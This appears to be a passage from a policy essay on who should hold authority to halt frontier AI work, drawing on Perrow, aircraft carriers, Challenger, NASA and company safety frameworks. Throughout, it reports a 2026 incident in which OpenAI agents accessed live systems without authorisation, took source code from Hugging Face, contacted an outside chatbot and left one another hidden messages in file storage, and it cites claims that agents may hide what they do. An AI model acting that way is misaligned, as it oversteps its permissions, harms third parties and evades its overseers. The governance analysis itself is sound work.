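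People disagree about the cause, which affects how much other companies need to know. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) accepted that the immediate lesson was about neglected cybersecurity, but its more serious concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do. The panel, which the UN General Assembly set up, suggested that AI safety might be becoming a matter of collective security as well as corporate governance. Tucker and colleagues object that the panel's explanation treats corporate misbehaviour as a technical mystery.

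Both diagnoses may be partly right. Poor security can explain why the agents succeeded, but not why they tried. If the attempt came from training methods that every developer uses, every developer needed to know about it in May. If the main fault was OpenAI's supervision of its own tests, better management and the threat of damages might have been enough.

### Ignorance, repeated errors, capture and delay

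A central body that received every report would still know less about each system than the engineers who run it. Defenders of central authority can answer that some rules need little local knowledge. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, for example, proposes that each developer devote a minimum share of its computing power to safety. Auditors inside the companies would check this share, and the government would adjust the minimum as models became more capable.

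An auditor might not be able to tell safety research from work that makes models more powerful. The project addresses this by requiring developers to publish all code and results from the safety share, with limited exceptions. A company that used the share to improve its products would be giving the improvements to its rivals. The rule would control how much a company spends on safety but not the quality of the research, so a developer could comply fully and learn nothing useful. It also wouldn't help an engineer decide whether to halt a run in the middle of the night.

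Critics of central authority also worry that a single mistaken rule would affect every developer at once. Suppose five developers each choose their own way of containing agents, and each choice has an independent 10% chance of a serious flaw. The chance that at least one developer has a flaw is 41%, but the chance that all five do is only 1 in 100,000. If a central body with more information instead chooses one method for all five, with a 4% chance of a serious flaw, both chances are 4%.

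The safer choice depends on how many failures the world can survive. If one failure is enough for a catastrophe, the central choice is much safer, with a risk of 4% rather than 41%. If the world could recover from one failure but not from five at once, separate choices are far safer. The central body could reduce the risk of a shared failure by setting a minimum standard and letting developers add different protections. This wouldn't help if the standard required something harmful, or if developers did only the minimum.

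A regulator may also come to serve the industry it oversees, a problem known as regulatory capture. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that when Amodei published his first essay, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and was winning the race he wanted to slow down. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. A limit on the rate of progress could make it harder for other companies to catch up, whatever its author intended. Smaller companies have similar worries about existing laws. Certain provisions of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply only to companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million, but startups dispute that this spares them the burden of compliance, according to Lawfare.

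Karpf's main concern, though, is whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself, which counts more against letting companies set the limits than against letting a public body set them. A rule that benefits a company also isn't necessarily bad. In the example of the two developers, both gain from a speed limit, and outsiders gain much more. The danger of capture is a reason to be careful about who writes the details and to include smaller companies and the public in writing them.

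Delay is a more practical problem. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. In four years, AI models went from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. An emergency moves even faster. Metz and Stone report that OpenAI's agents did much of their work against Hugging Face within 13 hours.

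Legislatures are slow, but a central body that already has its powers can act faster. Hastings-Woodhouse describes CRITIC, a system for sending urgent intelligence to the American president. In its first year it cut the time for a warning to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one, and officials now hold drills that aim for under ten minutes. However, someone must first recognise that a message is urgent, and delivering it quickly is easier than deciding how to respond. A central body is therefore too slow to be the only one with authority to order a stop, but it may be fast enough to extend a stop that someone on the spot has already ordered. Slower AI development would also give legislatures more time, which is part of Amodei's case for slowing down.

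### A board with limited jurisdiction

A body strong enough to stop every developer might abuse its power. This is most worrying if the same body also builds the most capable AI. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) explores whether human-level AI could radically concentrate the economy and break democratic institutions, which he treats as a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome. A government with the only such system would hold both political and economic power.

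To limit this danger, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a board of civilians with technical expertise oversee a single government AI project. The board could approve or forbid training a large model at a new level of computing power, and using a trained model for particular kinds of research inside the project. It could also halt the work. It would have no say in how the government used AI against its adversaries or what it negotiated after a pause.

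Before each major stage, the technical teams would give the board a safety case. The board would decide less risky, reversible matters by simple majority, such as whether to approve a new evaluation method. It would need a supermajority to approve steps that might be irreversible, such as starting to use a new model inside the project or resuming training after a pause.

Requiring four votes out of five instead of three makes a board less likely to approve a dangerous restart but more likely to block a safe one. Suppose each of the five members has an independent 10% chance of misjudging whether it is safe to resume. If three votes are enough, the board will approve about 0.9% of dangerous restarts and block the same share of safe ones. If it takes four, the board will approve only about 0.05% of dangerous restarts but block about 8% of safe ones. The stricter rule is better if a wrong approval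 is much worse than a delay. It is less clearly better if a rival country continues in the meantime, or if the blocked work would have made AI safer.

The board would share authority with staff below it, whose direct knowledge would matter most in stopping a training run. Any member of staff who suspected an extreme and imminent danger could halt a run immediately through a designated contact, who would carry out the order. The contact would not interact with the model, in case it had become able to manipulate people. Staff might have to justify the halt within an hour and take it to the board within several more hours, and the board would decide whether to resume. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that someone could use this power for sabotage, but thinks that requiring senior approval for longer halts would reduce the risk.

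Limiting the board to technical safety is harder than it sounds because, as Hastings-Woodhouse admits, there is no clear line between technical safety and strategy. Fear of an adversary could change how much risk members tolerate, even if they didn't mean it to. Her example is a model that makes intelligence forecasts. The board could check how often the model invents things, but deciding whether to rely on it also requires judging whether its forecasts could be self-fulfilling and how adversaries would respond.

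The board would also make a political choice about how much risk the public should bear. It would still make that choice if a separate team estimated the risks or if the board's jurisdiction were limited.

The choice of members could largely determine a central body's decisions. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests appointing them much as the United States appoints the board that oversees safety at its nuclear weapons facilities. The president appoints up to five experts, the Senate confirms them, and no party may have more than three seats, which gives some protection against control by one party. But AI experts disagree much more about the risks than nuclear safety experts do. In a survey she cites of 111 AI experts, most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk, and familiarity with those ideas strongly predicted how much risk they saw. She would choose members for their knowledge of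 catastrophic risks, which would probably also mean choosing more worried people. Choosing well-known machine learning researchers instead might produce a less worried board.

She leaves the wider problem of concentrated power to others, noting that a few companies already hold much of it. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the present arrangement is safe, but several companies and a government can at least restrain one another, and a single project would remove some of those restraints. An ordinary regulator poses much less danger because it can forbid things but has no powerful AI of its own. Most of the case for central authority also supports a regulator, so it gives little reason to put all development in a single project.

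### Many centres of authority

Some arrangements fall between leaving each company to decide and giving the decision to one body. Political scientists call a system polycentric if it has many centres of authority that make their own decisions but take account of one another. Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, spent much of her career studying such systems. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she examined fisheries, irrigation canals and mountain pastures where each user could gain by taking too much. She found that some groups had managed their resource for centuries under their own rules, while others had failed. According to the standard theory, users would ruin such a resource unless the state controlled it or someone owned it.

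The groups that lasted tended to have clear boundaries and rules that suited local conditions, and to let most users help change those rules. Members, or monitors accountable to them, watched for cheating, and penalties started small and rose for repeat offences. Larger systems had several layers, with local groups inside regional ones. Ostrom also studied American police forces and found that small departments often patrolled at least as well as large ones, while tasks such as running a crime laboratory suited a larger scale. By the same reasoning, an engineer could stop a run, a company could set its alarm thresholds, and a shared body could compare incident reports from everyone.

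AI development meets some of Ostrom's conditions. There are only a few frontier developers, they deal with one another repeatedly, and embedded assessors could do the checking. Amodei says good practices already spread informally. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says that other companies soon take more interest in those practices. This is his own account of his company's influence, and he accepts that there is commercial pressure in the other direction.

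The greatest difference between farmers who share a canal and frontier AI developers is who bears the harm. Farmers who take too much water damage their own harvests and those of neighbours they will meet again, whereas a developer can impose much of the harm on strangers who have no part in making its rules. A club of developers might therefore enforce its rules well but still choose rules that are too lax. To prevent this, outsiders would need a say in the club's rules, or a public authority with power over it.

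*Coordinated Pausing* sets out four ways in which developers might stop when evaluations find dangerous abilities:

- Each developer pauses voluntarily, under public pressure.
- Developers agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions.
- One auditor tests several developers' models, and all of them pause if any model fails.
- The law requires developers to test their models and to pause if they find dangerous abilities.

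Under the shared auditor arrangement, one model's failure would halt every member. This deals directly with competition, because no developer has to stop alone, and it gives each developer a reason to worry about its rivals' safety. But it does nothing about a company that refuses to join, and members might press the auditor to pass a doubtful model to avoid a halt. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who signed the employee letter, wanted developers to begin designing such mechanisms before the government got involved. Amodei similarly argued for voluntary standards alongside legislation because laws take time, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

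In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor make a broader case against relying on a central body. They argue for resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They prefer it to nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because they think restricting the technology would concentrate power and create single points of failure. Resilience would spread defences across society, for example in email filters, software repairs and hospitals' own checks.

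The Hugging Face incident offers some support for this view. Hugging Face cancelled the credentials before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible, and a researcher who worked for neither company, and whom nobody had assigned to investigate, later found traces OpenAI had missed. But the agents had downloaded source code and other information before the defenders stopped them. The delay was tolerable because, as Amodei says, nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

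Resilience works when people can recover from a failure and learn from it. Amodei fears that a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet before anyone learned enough to stop it. If he is right, some decisions need approval from outside the company before the danger appears. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly enough for defences to adapt, in which case a body with the power to approve every large training run could do more harm than the accidents it prevented.

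Some central powers are worth having on either view. A duty to report incidents would help Narayanan and Kapoor's many defenders as much as it would help a regulator. Rival governments may also accept it more readily than a slowdown in development. Trump refused to slow AI development, but his administration agreed to set up a channel with China for reporting AI incidents. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the two countries' talks to develop joint guidelines and prepare ways of checking compliance, so that they could act together later if they decided they had to.

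## How organisations running dangerous technology divide authority

Navies, space agencies and nuclear plant operators had to divide authority between head office and people on the spot long before AI companies did. Since the 1980s, sociologists and engineers have argued about whether any such division can prevent disasters.

### Perrow's dilemma

The sociologist Charles Perrow began the debate with *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his study of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. *Accidents, Normal*, his later summary of the theory, traces that accident to four failures. Three of them had happened before, the fourth was in a newly installed safety device, and the operators could easily have handled any one alone. Together, the failures produced readings that were correct but misleading. The operators cut back the emergency cooling water, as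 they had been trained to do, and over half of the core melted. All of it might have melted if someone who arrived about two hours later hadn't seen what the others had missed.

Perrow blamed two features of the plant. One was complex interaction, meaning that parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned or can easily see. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier one has complex interactions, because a fault in the later stage can spread to the earlier one. An assembly line is linear, since a breakdown in the middle won't interact unexpectedly with one near the end.

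The other feature was tight coupling, which means that steps follow one another quickly in a fixed order, and nobody can easily delay them or find substitutes. A dam is tightly coupled because nobody can hold back the water when it fails, but it is linear because everyone understands what is happening. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because it can replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision.

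| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport: central control suits them | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions: they need both central control and local discretion |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, post offices: either can work | Universities, research firms: local discretion suits them |

Tight coupling favours central control because events move fast and only people at the top can see the whole system. Complex interactions favour local discretion because only the operators can make sense of several small failures that combine in a new way. Perrow thought it "difficult, and perhaps impossible" for a system to be centralised and decentralised at once, and he found that most risky systems were too centralised. The only clear solution he saw was a thorough redesign that would make these systems less efficient.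 He argued that society should abandon some of the most dangerous ones.

Suppose an AI company tells its engineers to disconnect a cluster of machines as soon as an agent contacts an unknown address. When this happens, the engineer on call suspects that following the rule would make things worse, because the scheduling software would move the agent to another cluster where nobody is watching it. But if the company lets engineers decide for themselves, two of them may move their agents to the same spare cluster at the same moment. The decision requires both the engineer's knowledge of the fault and someone else's knowledge of the other clusters, and there may be no time to combine them.

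Perrow's evidence for the grid was weaker than his account of the dilemma. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) points out that Perrow put commercial aircraft in the dangerous corner, yet they have a very low accident rate, and that he put mining among the loosely coupled systems, yet it has always been dangerous. This test isn't quite fair, because Perrow's theory is about accidents that arise from unexpected interactions, and he attributed most mining accidents to the failure of a single part. But he also admitted that he might have judged some systems' complexity partly by how often they had accidents, which would make the theory circular.

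### Rank and expertise on aircraft carriers

In 1984, the political scientist Todd La Porte, the psychologist Karlene Roberts and the physicist Gene Rochlin, all at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that did hazardous work but had few accidents. They later called these high reliability organisations. La Porte, a former Marine Corps pilot, got the team aboard two US Navy aircraft carriers, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*.

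Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts followed the two ships through training and across the Pacific, under four captains. They report in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987) that during flight operations the crew behaved as if the ship had hardly any hierarchy, although the researchers had expected a constant series of formal orders. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on the deck had the authority and the duty to suspend flights if he saw a danger, without asking a superior. Officers might criticise his judgement afterwards, but they would not punish him for being wrong, and often congratulated him publicly for being right.

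Officers planned the next day's flights by arguing with one another, each protecting his own unit's safety while asking as much as he could of the others. A superior gave a direct order only when they could not agree. The researchers thought rank made this informal bargaining work, because everyone knew their place in the hierarchy. The ship's navigation bridge was run more formally.

In *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), La Porte and Paula Consolini compared the carriers with air traffic control and described three ways of working within one organisation. In quiet periods, people follow rank and standard procedures. When the pace rises, authority moves to whoever has the most relevant skill, whatever their rank. For example, when one controller's screen fills with planes, colleagues gather round to watch for trouble and make suggestions. In an emergency, people take up roles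 they have rehearsed. Karl Weick and other researchers later called the shift of authority towards skill "deference to expertise".

This directly answers Perrow, because it means an organisation can be centralised at one moment and decentralised the next. This depends on everyone recognising when to switch. The crew on a flight deck can see and hear that the pace has risen, whereas two engineers looking at the same alert may disagree about whether it is an emergency.

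The crews also checked one another constantly. Before each landing, teams had to set the four engines controlling the cables that catch the plane, and as many as a dozen people around the ship might listen to the settings. Crews on USS *Enterprise* had made about a million of these settings with no recorded error that cost an aircraft. Experienced staff guessed that six or seven serious errors had occurred across the whole fleet in 20 years.

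All this took a lot of practice. Almost the entire crew changed about every 40 months. After an ordinary refit, a ship needed many weeks just to qualify its deck for handling one aircraft at a time, and then gradually added more. When the Navy shortened one ship's preparation by two weeks to save money, Rochlin and colleagues saw higher risks to the crew and equipment.

### What the field studies cannot show

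The researchers chose organisations because they were successful, so they couldn't tell which practices had caused the success. A careless navy might also let sailors halt flights. To find out whether that power prevents accidents, someone would have to compare similar ships with and without it, or at least compare successful organisations with failed ones.

The definition of success was also generous. According to Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Roberts counted an organisation as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but hadn't. They object that almost any hazardous organisation would pass this test, because one can imagine a possible failure every second. They add that carrier landings have a higher accident rate than many other high-risk activities.

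The US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015, according to Flight Safety Australia. Those totals don't show how much the crews' habits helped, because the Navy also introduced angled decks and better landing systems over the same decades. A fair comparison would also have to allow for the number of aircraft and flights.

Records of near misses might have helped, but the Navy didn't require crews to report wrong cable settings that someone had corrected in time. As a result, nobody could say how often the first check failed. The later checks contributed far more to safety if the first one failed once in 100 settings than if it failed once in 100,000.

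The team also saw only part of each organisation. Flight operations are one of many tasks on a carrier, and *Organizing for Reliability* acknowledges that the units in the original research did not necessarily represent the wider organisation. The ships were operating in peacetime, so officers could cancel flights in bad weather without serious consequences.

Leveson and colleagues also deny that these systems combine complexity with tight coupling, the combination Perrow considered dangerous. Air traffic control keeps planes far apart and divides the sky into sectors, so that a controller has time to correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay a plane or send it elsewhere. If both are loosely coupled, their success shows that good design can prevent Perrow's dilemma, but not that an organisation can resolve it. Even so, the fieldwork recorded how people prevent trouble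 on ordinary days, which disaster inquiries rarely do.

### Near-accidents with nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He searched declassified records and interviewed people about accidents and false alarms, rather than observing operations directly. Nuclear forces seemed a favourable case for the optimists, since they had strict discipline, a lot of money and leaders who badly wanted to avoid an accident.

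He found many close calls. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots were preparing to go when an officer drove towards the runway, flashing his car's lights to stop them.

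Sagan also argued that extra safeguards can create new dangers. The Air Force kept a bomber near its early-warning radar in Greenland, so that headquarters could check whether a loss of contact with the radar meant an attack. In 1968, a bomber on this duty crashed near the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. None produced a nuclear explosion. If one had, headquarters might have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber, as it would have expected in an attack.

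According to Perrow, Sagan identified two parts of the theory that needed more emphasis. One was that people in a risky system face too much uncertainty to reason through everything that might go wrong. The other was that group interests within the forces made training less effective and often prevented learning from accidents. A unit might suffer for admitting to a near miss, but not if it described the event as proof of good safeguards. This is a reason for outsiders to investigate a unit's mistakes, even if its own members are the best at spotting them.

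Leveson and colleagues observe that one can read the same incidents as proof either that the forces were lucky or that their defences were strong. The Wisconsin case fits both readings, since the wiring failed but an officer noticed in time. Choosing between them would require knowing how many independent safeguards remained when each incident ended. If only one remained in several cases, luck would be the better explanation.

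### Decisions that are safe only locally

Leveson and her co-authors, most of them engineers, have a deeper objection to the idea that people on the front line should decide because they know the most. Ignoring a procedure sometimes prevents an accident and sometimes causes one, and usually nobody can tell which it will do until afterwards. An operator may understand the immediate problem perfectly and still lack information about the rest of the system.

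Leveson and colleagues use the example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. Different people had made decisions about the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable. Each decision could be sensible for the person making it, but nobody saw how they would combine. Leveson and colleagues conclude that safety is a property of the whole system and can't be established by checking each part separately.

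Their explanation of the sailor's power to halt flights differs from the Berkeley team's. A junior sailor on a carrier may abort a landing but may not order one. Aborting puts the plane into a safer state, and there is usually little other traffic nearby, so the sailor doesn't need to know much about the rest of the system. At a busy airport, a pilot who abandons a landing may come close to a plane taking off from a crossing runway, and this has led to near misses. Pilots still need to be able to abandon a landing, but someone with authority over the whole airport has to make doing so safe, for example by changing the take-off procedures.

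OpenAI's staff faced a similar situation before the breach of Hugging Face. After agents overloaded a piece of software, staff repaired it and deleted the agents' messages. This restored the service but did not address whatever had led the agents to leave messages there.

The Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which aims to keep submarines from flooding, succeeded with much less local discretion. Leveson and colleagues report that in the programme's first 45 years, no submarine was lost to hull failure. SUBSAFE covers only the hull and the systems needed to control flooding and recover from it. It operates under strict command and rarely conflicts with a submarine's mission, because a flooded submarine can't carry out its mission. The researchers doubt that a company could simply copy the programme. Still, its record suggests that strict central control works best for a short list of requirements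 that nobody should trade away. An AI company might centrally control the isolation of its most dangerous experiments and leave engineers more freedom elsewhere.

### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets that rubber O-rings should have sealed. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching if the rings were colder than 53°F (12°C), the coldest they had been on any earlier flight. The engineers expected the rings to be below freezing at launch.

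Managers at NASA challenged the engineers' evidence in a conference call. Thiokol asked for a break, during which a senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then voted, without the engineers, to launch. The officials who gave the final approval never heard that Thiokol had first advised against launching. The obvious lesson is that engineers should have had the power to stop the launch.

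The sociologist Diane Vaughan complicated this lesson in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), based on years of work with official records and interviews. The designers had expected hot gas never to reach the rings, but after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that it had damaged one. They ran tests, concluded that the ring would have sealed even with more damage, and accepted the risk as tolerable. They did much the same when later flights caused more damage, and recorded their reasoning in formal reviews.

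Vaughan called this gradual acceptance the normalisation of deviance. The engineers who objected in 1986 had taken part in it, although one of them, Roger Boisjoly, had warned in a memo six months earlier that the joint could cause a catastrophe. Vaughan found that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, and she saw little sign that they had knowingly broken them to keep to the schedule.

A run of safe flights was much weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. If each flight with a damaged ring had a 5% chance of disaster, there was still a 70% chance of getting through seven such flights safely. Leveson and colleagues say that having a second ring behind the first made people overconfident. The failure of the first ring led to the failure of the second, so the backup wasn't independent.

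The engineers were right about the cold but argued their case badly. They concentrated on flights with damaged rings, and one of the worst of these had launched in warm weather. The commission that investigated the accident also counted the flights without damage, and found damage on 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all 4 at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would have been about 1 in 300. NASA and Thiokol already had the figures needed to make this comparison that evening.

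A veto for engineers would have prevented the launch that morning, but it wouldn't have helped in the earlier reviews, where the engineers agreed to fly. Those reviews needed someone who hadn't taken part in accepting the damage and could ask why it was happening at all. On the last evening, simply keeping NASA's usual burden of proof might have been enough. Boisjoly later said that managers had asked the engineers to prove that it was unsafe to launch, when normally they had to prove that it was safe. Under the usual rule, even a poorly argued doubt would have stopped the countdown.

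### An independent technical authority at NASA

NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, on 1 February 2003. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing, and the shuttle broke up on its return to Earth, killing another seven people. Foam had come off on many earlier flights, and managers thought of it mainly as a maintenance problem. While *Columbia* was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers didn't pursue the request. Once again, engineers had to show that there was a danger before anyone would look for it.

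The investigation board found that the people who managed the shuttle's budget and schedule could also waive its technical requirements. Dulac and colleagues report that the shuttle had over 3,000 waivers for about 4,000 components whose failure could have destroyed it. The board recommended an independent technical authority, an engineering office that would be responsible for the technical requirements and decide on every waiver. The office would also decide which events counted as anomalies and independently check whether the shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

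NASA first gave this power to its chief engineer, who delegated it to selected engineers called technical warrant holders. Each was responsible for a system, such as the shuttle, or for a technical field. Leveson and others found gaps in the planned structure. In 2006, under a new administrator, Michael Griffin, NASA replaced the warrant holders with a chain of authority that ran from the chief engineer through the directors of NASA's field centres to their engineering staff. Separate chains covered safety and crew health. The change gave authority to departments that employed many engineers, but it passed through centre directors, who also had an interest in winning projects for their centres.

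Under NASA's later rules, a programme manager can accept the risk that remains only if the technical authority agrees that it is acceptable and everyone who will be exposed to it consents. A disagreement can go as high as the administrator.

The system had an early test in June 2006. NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed the next shuttle launch because foam might again come off the tank. Griffin overruled them. He argued that if the shuttle was damaged, the crew could shelter on the International Space Station, and both officials accepted that this reduced the danger to the crew. The shuttle flew safely in July.

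The safe flight is weak evidence that Griffin was right, since a shuttle with a 1 in 50 chance of being lost would usually return. But unlike in 1986, the person accepting the risk knew who objected and why, and he took responsibility publicly. An independent authority had made sure its warning reached him, though it didn't have the final say. A similar office in an AI company would help only if the chief executive couldn't replace its head for being inconvenient. This was less of a concern at NASA, which Congress and the press were watching closely.

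Independence also takes time and money, though perhaps less than managers fear. In a simulation of NASA's plans to return to the Moon, Leveson and colleagues found that trying to speed up development shortened the schedule by less than 2%, because engineers had to redo so much work, and made the design much less safe. Emphasising safety early improved both the budget and the schedule. The simulation covered only one organisation, so its results are at best suggestive for a company that trains AI models.

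### Toyota's andon cord

On a Toyota assembly line, a worker who notices a problem pulls a cord, which lights a signal board called an *andon* and alerts a team leader. The line usually keeps moving until the car reaches the end of that work station. If the team leader can fix the problem before then, a second pull of the cord cancels the stop. Otherwise, that part of the line halts.

Pulling the cord is therefore a request for help that stops the line unless the team leader acts. A Harvard Business School study of Toyota's Kentucky plant in 1992 reported that a worker typically pulled the cord almost a dozen times per shift, and that only about one of those pulls stopped the line. With so few stops, workers can pull the cord over a small doubt without much disruption. Because the line stops by default, the arrangement also avoids much of the trouble with relying on a distant manager to stop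 it.

An AI company could use the same default. When an engineer or a monitor flags a training run, the run would pause after ten minutes unless a second person had looked at the evidence and cancelled the pause. The run in which an OpenAI agent reached an outside chatbot would then have paused ten minutes after the alert, unless someone had cancelled the pause, instead of continuing for more than two hours. Ten minutes is still too long for an agent that can do its damage in seconds, so the company would need to cut off network access as soon as the run is flagged and apply the delay only to the rest of the run.

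The cord suits car factories partly because they are linear and loosely coupled. A worker can see a badly fitted door, and stopping the line for two minutes does not harm the cars. The power to stop may be equally useful elsewhere, but it will usually be harder to tell when to use it.

### AI training and deployment on Perrow's grid

Perrow's 2001 summary listed software failures among the newer kinds of risky system. In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich argued that in high-risk uses, people and AI must work together as a high reliability organisation. AI systems have changed a great deal since then, and different activities now belong in different parts of the grid.

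| Activity | Interactions | Coupling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model on stored text | Complex | Loose | Engineers can stop and return to a saved copy |
| Training an agent that can reach live systems | Complex | Tight | Its actions outside the company may be irreversible |
| Running a model on the developer's own servers | Complex | In between | The developer can withdraw the model, but a fault reaches every customer |
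| Letting an agent maintain hospital software | Complex | Depends on the hospital | Manual backups and approval steps add slack |
| Publishing a model for anyone to copy | Complex | Tight | Nobody can recall the copies |

All five have complex interactions. Engineers learn about a model's behaviour indirectly, from scores and transcripts, and agents can use ordinary tools in unplanned ways. OpenAI's agents used a place for storing files to leave one another messages. By Perrow's reasoning, the people closest to such systems need freedom to improvise.

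Coupling varies much more, and companies can change it. Perrow (1999), in *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity*, proposed dividing dangerous systems into units joined by monitored links, even though this would be less efficient. An AI company could give each agent its own credentials and storage, limit how quickly it can act, and require approval before it changes anything outside its cluster. These measures would make the agents slower and less useful, but engineers would make safer decisions in an emergency because they would have time to understand an alert and consult someone who can see the rest of the system. Someone with authority over all the company's clusters would have to impose these measures, because a single team gains little from slowing down its own agents.

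AI companies lack several of the conditions that helped the carriers, including stable technology. Leveson and colleagues count only a few major changes in about 75 years of carrier aviation. Rochlin and colleagues called the carrier the least stable environment they had studied, but they were referring largely to its changing crew and missions. A new sailor joins a crew that already knows how to land planes. At an AI company, an engineer with two years' experience may have gained most of it on models that behaved differently from the current one, so it is harder to know whose expertise to defer to.

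AI developers also get less rehearsal than carrier crews, who handle hundreds of landings before a deployment. A developer trains only a few of its largest models each year, and its engineers get much more practice at restarting a failed run than at stopping an agent that is trying to avoid restrictions. A company could create more practice by staging unannounced false incidents and timing how long staff take to notice, find someone with authority and shut the run down. These drills would probably reveal missing permissions and unanswered phones sooner than they would improve anyone's judgement about a new kind of model.

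Failure is also much easier to see on a ship. Everyone knows when a plane goes into the sea, and the crew can connect the loss with what they did a few minutes before. OpenAI's engineers saw unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but understood its significance only in July. If nobody recognises a failure, a team can do what the shuttle engineers did and accept a slightly stranger result each time because the last one seemed harmless. A company could slow this process by writing down the behaviour it expects before a run starts and requiring someone outside the team to approve any later changes.

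The carriers also had the advantage of losing little when they cancelled a flight in peacetime. A frontier developer that halts a training run may lose ground to a rival, so it is more like a carrier in wartime, when, as Leveson and colleagues note, the crew's safety may no longer come first. The Berkeley team did not observe how often sailors halt flights that their commanders urgently need.

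## Who can say yes and who can say no inside AI companies

AI companies have had to decide whether to halt work they badly wanted to finish, and in 2026 some halted it. Many also publish safety frameworks that set out which dangers they test for, which safeguards they require and how they approve releases. The frameworks describe who formally holds power, and the events of 2026 give some idea of who uses it.

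### Powers on paper

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the test results and safeguards for each new frontier model and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. A board committee can demand information, and the board can reverse the decision.

The advisory group is weaker than NASA's technical authorities, whose agreement a programme manager needs before accepting a risk. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and can make decisions without the group. The framework explicitly denies the group the power to "filibuster". But the group has the final say on whether an ambiguous case falls under the framework, and a model outside the framework doesn't need this review.

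Most of the table below is based on *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a review of 12 companies' frameworks by SaferAI, an organisation that assesses risk management at AI companies. The OpenAI row is based on OpenAI's own framework. "Not stated" means the published rules don't settle the matter, though a company may have internal rules that do.

| Company and document | Who recommends | Who approves | Who may halt work under way | Who can reverse a decision or hear a complaint |
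|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, framework of April 2025 | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Not stated for individual staff | Board can reverse; staff can report breaches of the framework |
| Anthropic, policy of May 2025 (replaced in February 2026) | No standing committee; the company seeks comments from staff and outside experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Policy promises procedures for pausing; holder not stated | Staff can report breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, with a route to the board for complaints about that officer; no appeal stated |
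| Google DeepMind, as scored in December 2025 | Not clear | Not clear; "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review changes to the framework | Not stated | Not stated |
| Microsoft, as scored in December 2025 | Not clear | Designated senior executives | Not stated | Internal audit; no appeal stated |
| Naver (South Korea), as scored in December 2025 | A research centre, with its role only partly described | Board or its risk management committee | Not stated | Not stated |

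The column on halting work is nearly empty because companies wrote these documents mainly to govern releases. An engineer who consulted one during a run might learn who will approve the model's release, but not whether they may stop the run themselves. A right to complain doesn't fill this gap, because an agent can do damage long before an investigation into a policy breach is finished.

OpenAI has added to its rules since 2025. In May 2026 it published a second document showing how its practices fit new laws in California and Europe, but kept the older framework as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting that framework too. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needed one safety review before moving from research to use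 inside the company and another before release to outsiders. The company added that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. This wording suggests that other staff make some of these decisions, which would be sensible if there are now many more of them. It does not specify which decisions must go to the company's leaders.

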